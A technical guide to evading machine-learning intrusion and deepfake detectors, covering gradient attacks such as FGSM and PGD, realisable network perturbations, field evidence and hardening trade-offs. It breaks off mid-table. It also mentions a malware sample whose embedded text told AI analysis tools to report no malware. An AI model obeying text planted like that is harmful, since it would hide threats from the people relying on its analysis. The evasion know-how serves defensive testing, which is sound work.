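# Attacks on machine-learning detectors of network intrusions and fake media: what to assume, how to test, how to harden

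## How detectors work and how they are attacked

A machine-learning detector scores each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Companies and public bodies use detectors to separate malicious network connections from benign ones, and synthetic images, audio and video from authentic ones. Unlike most uses of machine learning, both tasks involve opponents. Intruders and forgers change what they send once they suspect a detector is in use, so later inputs may not resemble earlier ones. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that the usual accuracy tests are unsuitable for judging how well such a system will withstand attack.

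### From packets to an alarm

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) monitors network traffic and raises alarms on suspected attacks. Older systems compare traffic with signatures, patterns that analysts wrote down from earlier attacks. According to *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024), signatures produce few false alarms but miss attacks nobody has recorded. Anomaly detection models normal behaviour and flags departures from it, so it can catch new attacks but usually raises more false alarms. Machine learning came into use largely to reduce the expert work of writing and updating rules.

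In an invented example, an intruder uses an office workstation to upload stolen files to an outside server. The NIDS groups all packets that share the same pair of addresses, pair of ports and protocol into a flow. When the connection closes, the system summarises the flow in three features: 20 megabytes sent, 40 seconds and 16,800 packets. It then divides each feature by its largest value in the training data (say 20 megabytes, 100 seconds and 28,000 packets), which gives 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6. The model turns these three numbers into one score, and the system alerts an analyst if the score is above a threshold.

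Real systems compute many more than three features, and some deep-learning systems derive their own from rawer data, but the summary still leaves out most of the information about the connection. Many different uploads would produce the same three numbers, and some combinations of numbers could not come from any upload, which matters a lot to the attacker.

### From a file to a verdict

A media detector starts from an image file or a recording. Software decodes the compressed image into a grid of pixels, often crops it to the face, resizes it to the dimensions the model accepts and rescales the pixel values, which normally run from 0 to 255. For audio, the software resamples the recording, cuts it into short windows and commonly converts these into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy each frequency carries over time. A neural network maps the result to a score. For a video, the system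 may average the scores of many frames. It then compares the score with a threshold to classify the media as authentic or synthetic.

A fake-media detector takes pixels or spectrogram values as input and learns in training which features to compute from them, instead of using hand-picked features such as duration or packet count. The preprocessing steps deserve as much attention as the model, because resizing or recompression can erase a small change an attacker made to the file.

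### Measuring a detector with and without an attacker

By convention, malicious or synthetic inputs are called positives. The true positive rate is the share of positives that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of benign or authentic inputs that do. Lowering the threshold increases both rates.

Even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than people can handle. Suppose a network carries a million benign flows and 100 malicious ones each day. A detector with a 95% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate would raise 95 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

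To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and report the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. If three malicious flows score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and three benign flows score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the malicious flow scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.78. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, including ones no operator would choose, a detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the very low false positive rates needed on a busy network.

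Two more figures describe a detector under attack. The attack success rate is the share of previously detected inputs that the detector misses once attackers have altered them. The detection rate under attack is the share of all malicious or fake inputs that the detector still catches after attackers have altered them. If a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious flows and an attack hides 270 of those 900, the attack success rate is 30%. If the detector still misses the 100 flows it missed at the start, the detection rate under attack is 63% (630 of 1,000). A reader who sees only the attack success rate may think the detector still catches 70% of malicious flows. The detection rate under attack doesn't show by itself how many of the misses the attack caused.

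Either figure means little without the strength of the attack. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recommend plotting performance against attacks of increasing strength. They sketch curves for two hypothetical classifiers, in which the one with better accuracy on clean data degrades faster and falls below the other. A buyer who looked only at clean accuracy would pick the classifier that performs worse under stronger attacks.

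### Routes of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage at which the attacker intervenes, the attacker's goal and knowledge, and the capabilities the attack requires. The goals are to make the model give wrong answers that suit the attacker (an integrity violation), to make it useless to its owners (an availability breakdown), or to extract private information from it. For example, an intruder who slips past a NIDS commits an integrity violation, while one who provokes so many false alarms that the analysts switch the system off causes an availability breakdown.

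In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained detector misses it, which requires control over only that input. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the detector's training data. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning that makes the detector fail only when a chosen trigger is present, so the attacker must both tamper with the training data and later add the trigger to an input.

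Media detectors can also fail on kinds of synthetic content that were absent from their training data. A detector trained on the output of older image generators may respond to traces that a new generator does not leave. A fake from the new generator can then go undetected even if the forger does not alter it or know that a detector exists. The NIST taxonomy has no separate class for this problem. The closest it comes is a passage on real-world evasion, in which Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, some using masks and some using deepfakes. Distinguishing unfamiliar content from evasion is useful in practice because a detector can catch carefully altered copies of familiar fakes and still miss an unaltered fake from a new source.

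Research on these attacks is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by changing a few words. In 2006 researchers poisoned a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2013 Biggio's group (in the work cited above, whose open copy dates from 2017) and Szegedy's group independently used gradients to construct evasive inputs. Szegedy's group showed that changes too small to see could fool deep image classifiers, and interest then grew rapidly. Many newcomers thought the field began in 2014. Biggio and Roli set out to correct this mistake, and *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of the subject by Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), was still correcting it. By July 2024 NIST counted more than 11,000 papers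 published since 2021.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and trained parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but Vassilev and colleagues justify the assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. They also class adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, as white-box. A black-box attacker does not know the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the results. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. In a common version, the attacker knows the feature representation and has some data similar to the training set, but does not have the trained model.

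A black-box attacker's task depends on what the detector returns. If it returns a score, the attacker can estimate which small changes lower that score. If it returns only a verdict, the attacker has to search for the boundary between alarm and no alarm. This is harder, though Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods for image models typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A transfer attack can avoid querying the target altogether, because the attacker trains a substitute model and develops the attack on it before using the attack against the real detector. Biggio and colleagues suggest that an attacker might record some of the network's own traffic to train the substitute.

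Sources disagree about how little a black-box attacker can know. The NIST taxonomy includes attackers with no knowledge of the system. Biggio and Roli doubt that such attackers exist, because an attacker must at least know what the detector is for and which kinds of change could affect it. In their malware example, adding any amount of code that never runs has no effect on a detector that watches programs as they run. Their view is the safer one to adopt when evaluating a detector, because it means that keeping the model secret hides less than one might hope. For example, an attacker facing a secret image model still knows that its inputs are pixels.

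### Evasion as an optimisation problem

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that is large when the model's answer is wrong. The evader keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to make the loss larger. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

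max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ in S

where x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and δ the perturbation. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Its size is the perturbation budget. A common choice for images lets every pixel value move by at most ε in either direction.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solves the problem approximately in one step:

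x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each number in the input. FGSM uses only the direction and moves every number by the full ε. For images, the attacker then clips the result to keep every pixel value within the valid range (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. After each one the attacker computes the gradient afresh at the new position, and if the total change has gone over budget, brings the input back to the nearest permitted point:

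xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

Here α is the step size, and Π returns the input to the permitted set. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from up to 100,000 random starting points around single images, and the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjecture that no other attack that uses only gradients will do much better. Their evidence comes from two small image datasets, and they acknowledge that there could be isolated points with much higher loss that PGD does not reach. If PGD fails to evade a detector, a strong search has failed, but an evasive input may still exist.

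### A worked example

The stolen upload has the features 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6. Let the detector be linear, with weights 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3 and a bias of −0.6, and let it raise an alarm whenever the score is above zero. The score is

0.8 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.18

and the detector raises an alarm. In a linear model the gradient of the score is simply the list of weights, so the attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one. Let the budget be 0.15 per feature.

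| Feature (scaled) | Weight | Original | All three moved | First feature fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Duration | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Packets | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| **Score** | | **0.18** | **−0.06** | **0.06** |
| **Result** | | alarm | no alarm | alarm |

For a malicious flow, the usual training loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)). This loss rises from about 0.61 to 0.72 as the score falls from 0.18 to −0.06, so maximising the loss is equivalent to minimising the score. FGSM gives the exact optimum for a linear model, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. PGD with steps of 0.05 reaches the same point in three steps, passing through scores of 0.10 and 0.02, and any further step would be projected back to the edge of the budget.

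The attack succeeds mainly because of the direction of the change. Each of the three features can move up or down by 0.15, which gives eight combinations, and only one of them stops the alarm. With thousands of features, random noise would seldom produce the right combination, but the gradient gives it immediately.

The example also shows why inputs with many numbers are so vulnerable. The largest possible drop in the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.15 × 1.6 = 0.24, and that sum tends to grow with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Even if the average absolute weight were only 0.001, changing each number by 0.007 (on a scale from 0 to 1) could shift a linear score by about 1.05. Goodfellow and colleagues used an invisible perturbation of that size to change a large image classifier's answer. In a simpler test, a linear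 model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM raised to 99%, though with a much larger budget of 0.25 per pixel.

They then argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this explanation. Between an ordinary input and its FGSM version, networks departed from linearity more than they did in random directions. FGSM often works anyway, but its single step can miss when the loss surface is curved, so it is worth also testing with PGD.

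Attackers also have reason to go past the boundary. A score of −0.06 escapes only narrowly, and the operator could catch the upload again by lowering the threshold to −0.1. Biggio and colleagues therefore have the attacker push the score as low as the budget permits. If the attacker works from a substitute model, however, following the gradient can lead into regions with little training data, where the substitute's scores are unreliable. To counter this, they draw the altered input towards known benign examples, which may require larger changes but makes the evasion more dependable.

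### Feature space and problem space

Everything in the table happens in feature space, the space of numbers that the model receives. The intruder has no access to those numbers and can alter only packets, which belong to the problem space, the space of real objects.

In actual traffic, the successful attack means sending 17 megabytes instead of 20, taking 55 seconds instead of 40 and using 12,600 packets instead of 16,800. If the intruder needs to send all 20 megabytes in that one connection, the first feature cannot change, so the score stops at 0.06 and the detector still raises the alarm. With only two features to change, the intruder would need a budget of more than 0.225 per feature to escape detection, twice the 0.1125 needed to reach the boundary when all three can change.

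Even 0.06 is too optimistic for the intruder. Sending 20 megabytes in 12,600 packets means almost 1,600 bytes per packet, but a standard Ethernet frame carries at most 1,500, so no real upload has those features. The intruder also cannot always change one feature at a time. Sending extra packets to keep the connection open lengthens its duration, as intended, but raises the packet count, which pushes the score back up. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call such unintended changes side-effect features. A realisable sample is an altered input that could exist and still does what the attacker wants, and only realisable samples threaten a working NIDS. Many published attacks do not establish that their samples are realisable. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network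 Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), even the existing attacks that modify packets lack a check that the traffic remains malicious.

Pierazzi and colleagues trace the difficulty to the mapping from objects to features. For software and flow summaries, this mapping usually cannot be inverted or differentiated, so the attacker has to try real modifications and see how the features change. Images are easier because a gradient can pass through the network back to the pixels, which shows the attacker which pixels to change. However, the altered pixels must still become whole numbers between 0 and 255, the picture must look right to a person, and the change must survive any compression and resizing before the file reaches the model.

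## Deciding which attackers to plan for

An operator cannot defend against every published attack, and many of those attacks may never be used outside the laboratory. Arguments about which ones matter tend to conflate three claims. The first, that criminals evade machine-learning detectors, has strong evidence behind it. The second is that they use gradient methods to do so, but researchers who looked for criminal cases found none. The third is that criminals evade machine-learning network intrusion detection systems (NIDS), with or without gradient methods. Evidence on this comes almost entirely from researchers' own experiments, so the operator of a NIDS has to reason partly from neighbouring fields.

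### Evasion in the field

Attacks on phishing detectors are the best documented. Many of these detectors use machine learning to judge whether a web page imitates the look of a well-known brand. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined data from one such detector that a security company was running. In July 2022 alone, some 9,000 phishing pages scored so close to the threshold that experts had to review them by hand. The vast majority resembled nothing in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found tricks that the security field has known for decades.

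In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) used 100 pages from this collection, on which phishers had blurred logos, added background patterns or made similar changes. They say these pages bypassed the detector, and they count all 9,000 as false negatives, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues describe them as uncertain cases. The difference matters because a page that an expert reviews and blocks makes some work for the defender but gains the phisher nothing. The detector may also be only one part of a product. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed users evasive pages from a commercial system, and Yuan and colleagues point out that those pages had passed a single component of it.

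A phishing page must also deceive a person. Yuan and colleagues showed screenshots to 470 people, in two groups of 235, and told them that the task was to spot phishing. Participants recognised 63% of the altered pages from the live web, against 51% of ordinary phishing pages. On these figures, altered pages deceive about a quarter fewer people (37 in 100, down from 49), though the ordinary pages came from a dataset released in 2018, so the two sets may have differed in other ways too. A phisher could well accept the loss, since a page that the detector blocks deceives nobody. Some changes that the researchers made themselves, such as a new background image, had no measurable effect on how often people recognised the page as phishing, but people recognised pages with added typos 85% of the time.

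Email gives similar evidence. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, analysed phishing messages that recipients at five companies had reported over ten months. All of them had passed every security layer in place, so they evaded whole working systems, but this doesn't show how much of the failure was due to machine learning.

### Incidents and demonstrations in ATLAS

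The most widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems is the *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS), which the US non-profit MITRE published in 2020 and still updates. It labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. An exercise is a demonstration by researchers or by a red team (people who attack a system to test it). The entries most relevant to detectors include both incidents and exercises.

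| ATLAS entry | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-page detector | Incident | Adversarial pages from an unknown source turned up in a commercial detector's logs |
| Camera hijack | Incident | Fraudsters passed a tax system's face check with generated video and sent invoices to supposed clients |
| Malware prototype | Incident | An unknown author embedded text telling AI analysis tools to report no malware; it failed in tests |
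| ProKYC | Tool on sale, use described as a scenario | The tool makes false identity documents and matching deepfake selfie videos |
| Mobile identity check | Exercise | A vendor's red team passed a face check with face-swapped video |
| Microsoft Azure service | Exercise | A red team computed evasive inputs with full access to the model, then used them on the live service |

A case that MITRE labels an incident did not necessarily have a victim. MITRE gives the malware prototype that label even though Check Point, the security company that found it, judged its code incomplete. The phishing entry, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, may well describe the same detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, so counting it as independent confirmation would be unwise. The tax fraud is the clearest success. According to PromptRiskDB's *Camera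 Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, the attackers impersonated a victim and used the access they gained to further an invoice fraud.

ProKYC is harder to classify. Reports in 2024 described it as a tool sold to defeat "know your customer" (KYC) checks, the identity checks that financial firms run on new clients. The ATLAS entry, as PromptRiskDB reproduces it, lists the steps in the past tense, as actions a bad actor took to get through a check, but its introduction presents them as what a bad actor could do with the service. The entry is therefore good evidence that someone thinks there is a market for such tools, but weaker evidence of how often they work.

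The mobile identity check case is dated October 2024 and became public in December 2025. iProov (2025), whose red team produced it, said it confirmed a critical, high-risk vulnerability, but iProov sells identity verification and benefits from that description. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reported that the team had worked in a test environment, and the entry describes financial harm only as something the researchers could have caused. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) surveyed 17 face-swapping programs and found that many were imperfect but a few were good enough to undermine remote identity checks in real time.

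All three face-check cases involve criminals or their suppliers feeding synthetic video into the check in place of a live camera image. None of them shows anyone adjusting pixels to lower a particular detector's score, the attack that most evasion research studies. In the only table entry where attackers optimised inputs with full access to the model, PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, the attackers were a red team.

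Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, applied a stricter test to ATLAS cases and well-known papers. They counted an event as real only if it happened outside academia, to an organisation that did not want it, and with intent to harm. They found that supposedly real-world cases often failed this test, either because researchers had attacked a production system without malice or because the attack would not have served any plausible attacker's goals.

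### The case that real attackers guess

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" by Apruzzese and colleagues grew out of a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess. The group searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computation. The phishing pages also suggested that attackers guess. But the group conceded at the end of their 2023 presentation slides that they could not yet prove the claim, so the title goes further than the evidence. You can't tell from a finished web page with a blurred logo whether its maker computed the blur or tried several by hand.

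Besides the missing incidents, their case rests on the fact that a model is usually one component of a larger system, and an attacker has to get past all of it. In Facebook's spam-detection system, the first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that need many queries. Every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques, and relatively few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The verdict reflects several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer learns little from any one attempt. An attack that succeeds against the bottom model in isolation may never reach it in the full system.

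The time and money an attack takes also matter when deciding which attackers to plan for. In a 2021 contest to evade a black-box phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who values time might prefer the third-placed team's method, but researchers rank attacks by the number of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021, of which 88 dealt with adversarial machine learning. Only three of those 88 gave any cost in money, and none counted human labour. They conclude that defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common.

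Raff and colleagues approach the question from the defender's budget. A robust model, meaning one trained to resist evasion, usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, p the share of inputs that are attacks, cₙ the cost of an ordinary error and cₐ the cost of an error on an attack. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, and that the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on anything else. The two models then cost the same when

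cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = pA. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, robustness is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. Robust training can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times the computation, which counts further against it. Raff and colleagues conclude from this model that attacks are "less probable in most business contexts" and that most companies should not build robust models.

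The assumptions about success are generous to robustness, which makes the conclusion more persuasive. It depends heavily on equal costs, however. If an error on an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even loss becomes

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

and with k = 10 the tolerable loss in the same example rises from 0.95 to about 8.7 points. On the network described earlier, with 100 malicious flows among a million benign ones and 99% accuracy, equal costs would justify giving up less than 0.01 points even if every intruder attacked the model. If a missed intrusion cost a thousand times as much as a false alarm, the figure would be about 9 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that costs can differ by orders of magnitude, and their example is a loan that a fraudster moves beyond legal reach.

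"Most business contexts" also includes many models that nobody has a reason to fool. Raff and colleagues say the risk is particularly relevant to fraud, malware and intrusion detection, and they expect a model that faces potentially hostile customers to attract more attacks than an internal one. The operator of a detector can therefore take little reassurance from their general finding, although comparing costs is still useful.

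### The case against practical attacks on a NIDS

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy, is the most detailed sceptical work on attacks on network detectors. The March 2026 version, a draft for comment, reviews attacks published from 2022 onwards and arranges their prerequisites in an attack tree. The tree's root is the attacker's goal, and each branch sets out what the attacker must have or do to reach it.

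Attacks in feature space are highly impractical, according to elShehaby and Matrawy, because an outsider normally cannot reach the feature values inside the network intrusion detection system (NIDS). The attacker would also need to know which features can change and have up-to-date knowledge of the model. An attacker who changes packets instead must keep the samples realisable and work out which changes produce the desired feature values, which requires nearly all the knowledge needed for a feature-space attack.

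Network features constrain attackers in ways that pixels do not. A flag is either 0 or 1, some protocol numbers have no assigned meaning, and the machine at the other end determines how many packets it sends back. Querying a network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is also difficult because it sends its alarms only to the operator. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an attacker with enough control over the NIDS to query it freely would not need gradients, because trial and error would be enough.

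Each leaf in the tree records a judgement about feasibility rather than a measured probability. Some of these judgements depend on how an organisation has set up its NIDS. For example, an intruder gets a crude yes-or-no signal of whether each connection was flagged if the system blocks connections automatically, but not if it only alerts an analyst.

elShehaby and Matrawy mark three routes as having some feasibility and find a published attack for each, though they keep the word "practical" in quotation marks.

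An attacker can make blind changes without knowing anything about the model. In a 2024 study by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, the attacker controls an infected machine inside an organisation and pads its packets at random. Without feedback, the attacker cannot tell whether the padding helps. The padding can make the traffic easier to detect, and for some models it makes no significant difference.

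The second route is to infer the detector's behaviour from side channels such as response times, processor load and dropped packets, as Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini proposed in 2025. These signals also vary with network load and hardware. Collecting enough of them requires access to the network for a long time, and the defenders may notice the intruder before then. An attacker who can read processor load presumably already has a foothold, so fewer people could try this.

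The third is a transfer attack. In the scenario tested by Debicha and colleagues (2023), botnet operators record traffic from infected machines, train a substitute model on it, and adjust the duration, packet count and byte count of their own connections. The experiment gave the attacker half of the target's training data, which elShehaby and Matrawy consider far more than anyone could collect by listening to traffic. An attack that fools the substitute may still fail against the real NIDS.

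These objections weaken particular experiments more than they rule out the routes. An attacker with less data would probably build a worse substitute, and a test with realistic traffic can measure how much worse.

### Retraining as a moving target

elShehaby and Matrawy also ask whether routine retraining would spoil a gradient attack. They built their own NIDS in three versions: an ordinary neural network, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine. They used a public dataset from 2018 that is divided by day, and retrained each model daily on a random sample of all the data so far. The attacker received full knowledge of the model on the first day and computed perturbations in feature space. The researchers then attacked the current model, the model after one retraining and the model after two, always with gradients from the first day. For PGD, the results were:

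| Model | Measure | Before attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| | Detection rate | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| | Detection rate | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | Accuracy | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
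| | Detection rate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

elShehaby and Matrawy emphasise that every model recovered to over 90% accuracy after a day, without any training on attacked inputs. The detection rates are less reassuring. The neural network had missed practically nothing before the attack. After one retraining it still missed 10% of the malicious flows, and after the second it missed 14%.

Accuracy also combines missed attacks with false alarms, because the researchers perturbed the whole test set, including benign flows. At its worst, the convolutional network still caught 92% of malicious flows. Its accuracy fell to 58% mainly because it raised alarms on roughly three quarters of the benign ones (calculated from its 55% precision on balanced data). An intruder trying to evade detection can't alter everyone else's traffic and has no reason to.

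The data are another reason to doubt these results. Other researchers had found numerous errors in the dataset's features and labels. elShehaby and Matrawy agree with them, and also removed outliers and balanced the classes, so the test set does not resemble traffic on a real network, where malicious flows are rare. The dataset's creators staged various scenarios and collected the data day by day. Adding a day may therefore have changed the models more than adding a day of office traffic would, which could explain why the support vector machine went from catching nothing to catching everything.

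The largest limitation is that the attacker gets complete knowledge of the model on the first day and never updates it. Someone who could obtain the model once might do so again, or could train a substitute on several days of traffic and look for changes that work against all the versions. The experiment supports only the claim that old knowledge of a model becomes less useful when the model changes. Retraining helps most against the attack that elShehaby and Matrawy consider least practical. They acknowledge that it offers no protection against blind changes, which use no gradients and which they consider the most practical attack.

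### Reasons to assume attacks anyway

Some security engineers would prepare for capable attackers even without a record of them, partly because designs leak. MITRE points out that companies often build on open-source architectures and that their employees publish papers and blog posts about their systems. It rates the acquisition of public AI artefacts, such as datasets and model files, as "realized", its grade for techniques that real attackers have used. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reports that leaked information could have let a malicious person download details of the models at Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. Published attacks can also work on newer systems than the ones they were designed for. Miao et al. (2023) found that an evasion technique from earlier research still worked on one of the two classifiers in the newer generation of a widely used phishing detector.

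Leaks justify planning for an attacker who knows a detector's general design and perhaps its feature set. They are a weaker reason to assume that the attacker has the parameters of a privately trained model. A leak also does not show that anyone has used it to evade detection.

Successful evasion may also leave no record. The companies that Boulila and colleagues studied learned of the messages because recipients noticed and reported them. A network flow has no human recipient to report it, so an intrusion that a NIDS misses may stay unknown until something else goes wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), an interview study, found that security engineers mostly lacked the means to detect attacks on machine-learning systems or respond to them. Finding no gradient attacks in public incident databases is therefore weak evidence that they do not happen. *A No-Defense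 Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still reports no concrete evidence of a gradient attack on intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and did not run a new search.

A lack of recorded attacks doesn't show whether they are common or rare, since records would be missing both if attacks went undetected and if none took place. The limited evidence on unreported incidents suggests that attacks are rare. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) asked practitioners about incidents that had never reached the media and concluded that attacks on machine learning are less common than ordinary security incidents. Missing records are a good reason to spend money on looking for missed attacks, by investigating a sample of traffic that raised no alarm or tracing confirmed intrusions back to the flows that carried them.

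Observed attacks are enough to support the case for planning for simple methods. Phishers got past a production detector by blurring logos. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) holds up earlier work on spam as a model for the field because it began with a real spammer tactic, misspelling the words that filters look for. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to sceptics by arguing that an attacker who does not compute gradients could try random changes and keep the best one, though the study assumes such an attacker and does not document one. Random search also requires some measure of success, which a malware author may get by scanning files but an intruder may not get from a NIDS that gives no feedback.

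Evasion can be simple, which is a strong reason to test simple changes first. It also means that criminals who don't compute gradients may still evade detection. But it doesn't justify hardening a detector against the largest perturbation that a gradient can find. A detector that withstands PGD within a small budget may still fail when someone changes the background.

### From evidence to a decision

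Planning can usefully start with the feedback an attacker can get. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* interprets the ATLAS cases as following a pattern in which the attacker first finds a way to query the model without limit. A public site that scores uploaded images gives attackers this access, and an identity check that lets applicants retry gives them part of it. Operators of both should plan for repeated attempts by people using bought tools or software that automates the guessing. Operators of a NIDS that only alerts analysts should plan first for an intruder on an infected machine who makes simple changes without knowing whether they work, and then for one who has a substitute model. A white-box attack is still useful as a worst-case test, but its success rate does not predict losses.

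How much to spend depends on how many attackers adapt. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a detector faces 200 attempts a year and misses 5% of ordinary attempts and 70% of those that attackers have adapted to evade it. If a share q of the attempts is adapted, the expected number of misses is

200 × [0.05(1 − q) + 0.70q] = 10 + 130q

Now suppose a hardened version misses only 30% of adapted attempts but, because hardening made it somewhat less accurate, misses 8% of ordinary ones. Its expected misses are 16 + 44q.

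| Share of attempts adapted | Misses, original detector | Misses, hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 16 |
| One in ten | 23 | 20 |
| Half | 75 | 38 |

Hardening becomes worthwhile when about 7% of attempts are adapted. The threshold is lower if the attackers who adapt are also the more dangerous ones. If each of their successes did five times as much harm as an ordinary miss, it would fall to about 1.5%. Extra false alarms and the cost of hardening would raise it. An operator may be sure that attackers sometimes adapt but not know whether they do so in one attempt in a hundred or one in ten, and the decision to harden may depend on which it is.

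Past misses can help estimate the share of attempts that are adapted. If one attempt in ten were adapted, the original detector's 23 misses would include 14 adapted ones, or about 61%. If a review of confirmed misses found signs of adaptation in only 10%, the same miss rates would imply that fewer than 1% of all attempts were adapted. The 9,000 phishing pages suggest the share may be low, since most were just unfamiliar to the detector, but they were uncertain cases from one company in one month, not a sample of the detector's misses. The estimate also depends on the 70% miss rate for adapted attempts, which has to come from a test using changes an attacker could really make.

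## Testing an intrusion detector with traffic an attacker could send

To measure how many adapted attacks a detector misses, an operator needs altered traffic that the assumed attacker could really send. The result is easiest to trust if the work follows this order:

1. List what the attacker controls: which machines, which direction of the traffic, and what feedback from the detector.
2. Write down the constraints that altered traffic must meet.
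3. Generate altered traffic that might evade the detector.
4. Check that each sample is valid traffic and that the attack in it still works.
5. Count how many of the remaining samples the detector misses.

Many researchers begin at the third step. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) cites a review in which He et al. found that most studies of attacks on network detectors reuse methods designed for images and ignore the differences between the two fields.

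### One connection, feature by feature

Suppose an intruder on an infected office workstation is guessing passwords on a file server. In one connection, the workstation sends 10 packets, spread evenly over 9 seconds, and the server returns 8. The server closes any login attempt after 12 seconds. The intruder considers either inserting five 500-byte dummy packets between the real ones or stretching the connection by two seconds.

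| Feature | Set by | Original | Five dummy packets | Two seconds' delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | Intruder | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Bytes sent | Intruder | 1,000 | 3,500 | 1,000 |
| Duration | Intruder, up to the server's limit | 9 s | 9 s | 11 s |
| Packets returned | Server | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| Bytes returned | Server | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Average size of sent packets | Follows from packets and bytes sent | 100 bytes | 233 bytes | 100 bytes |
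| Average gap between sent packets | Follows from duration and packets sent | 1.00 s | 0.64 s | 1.22 s |
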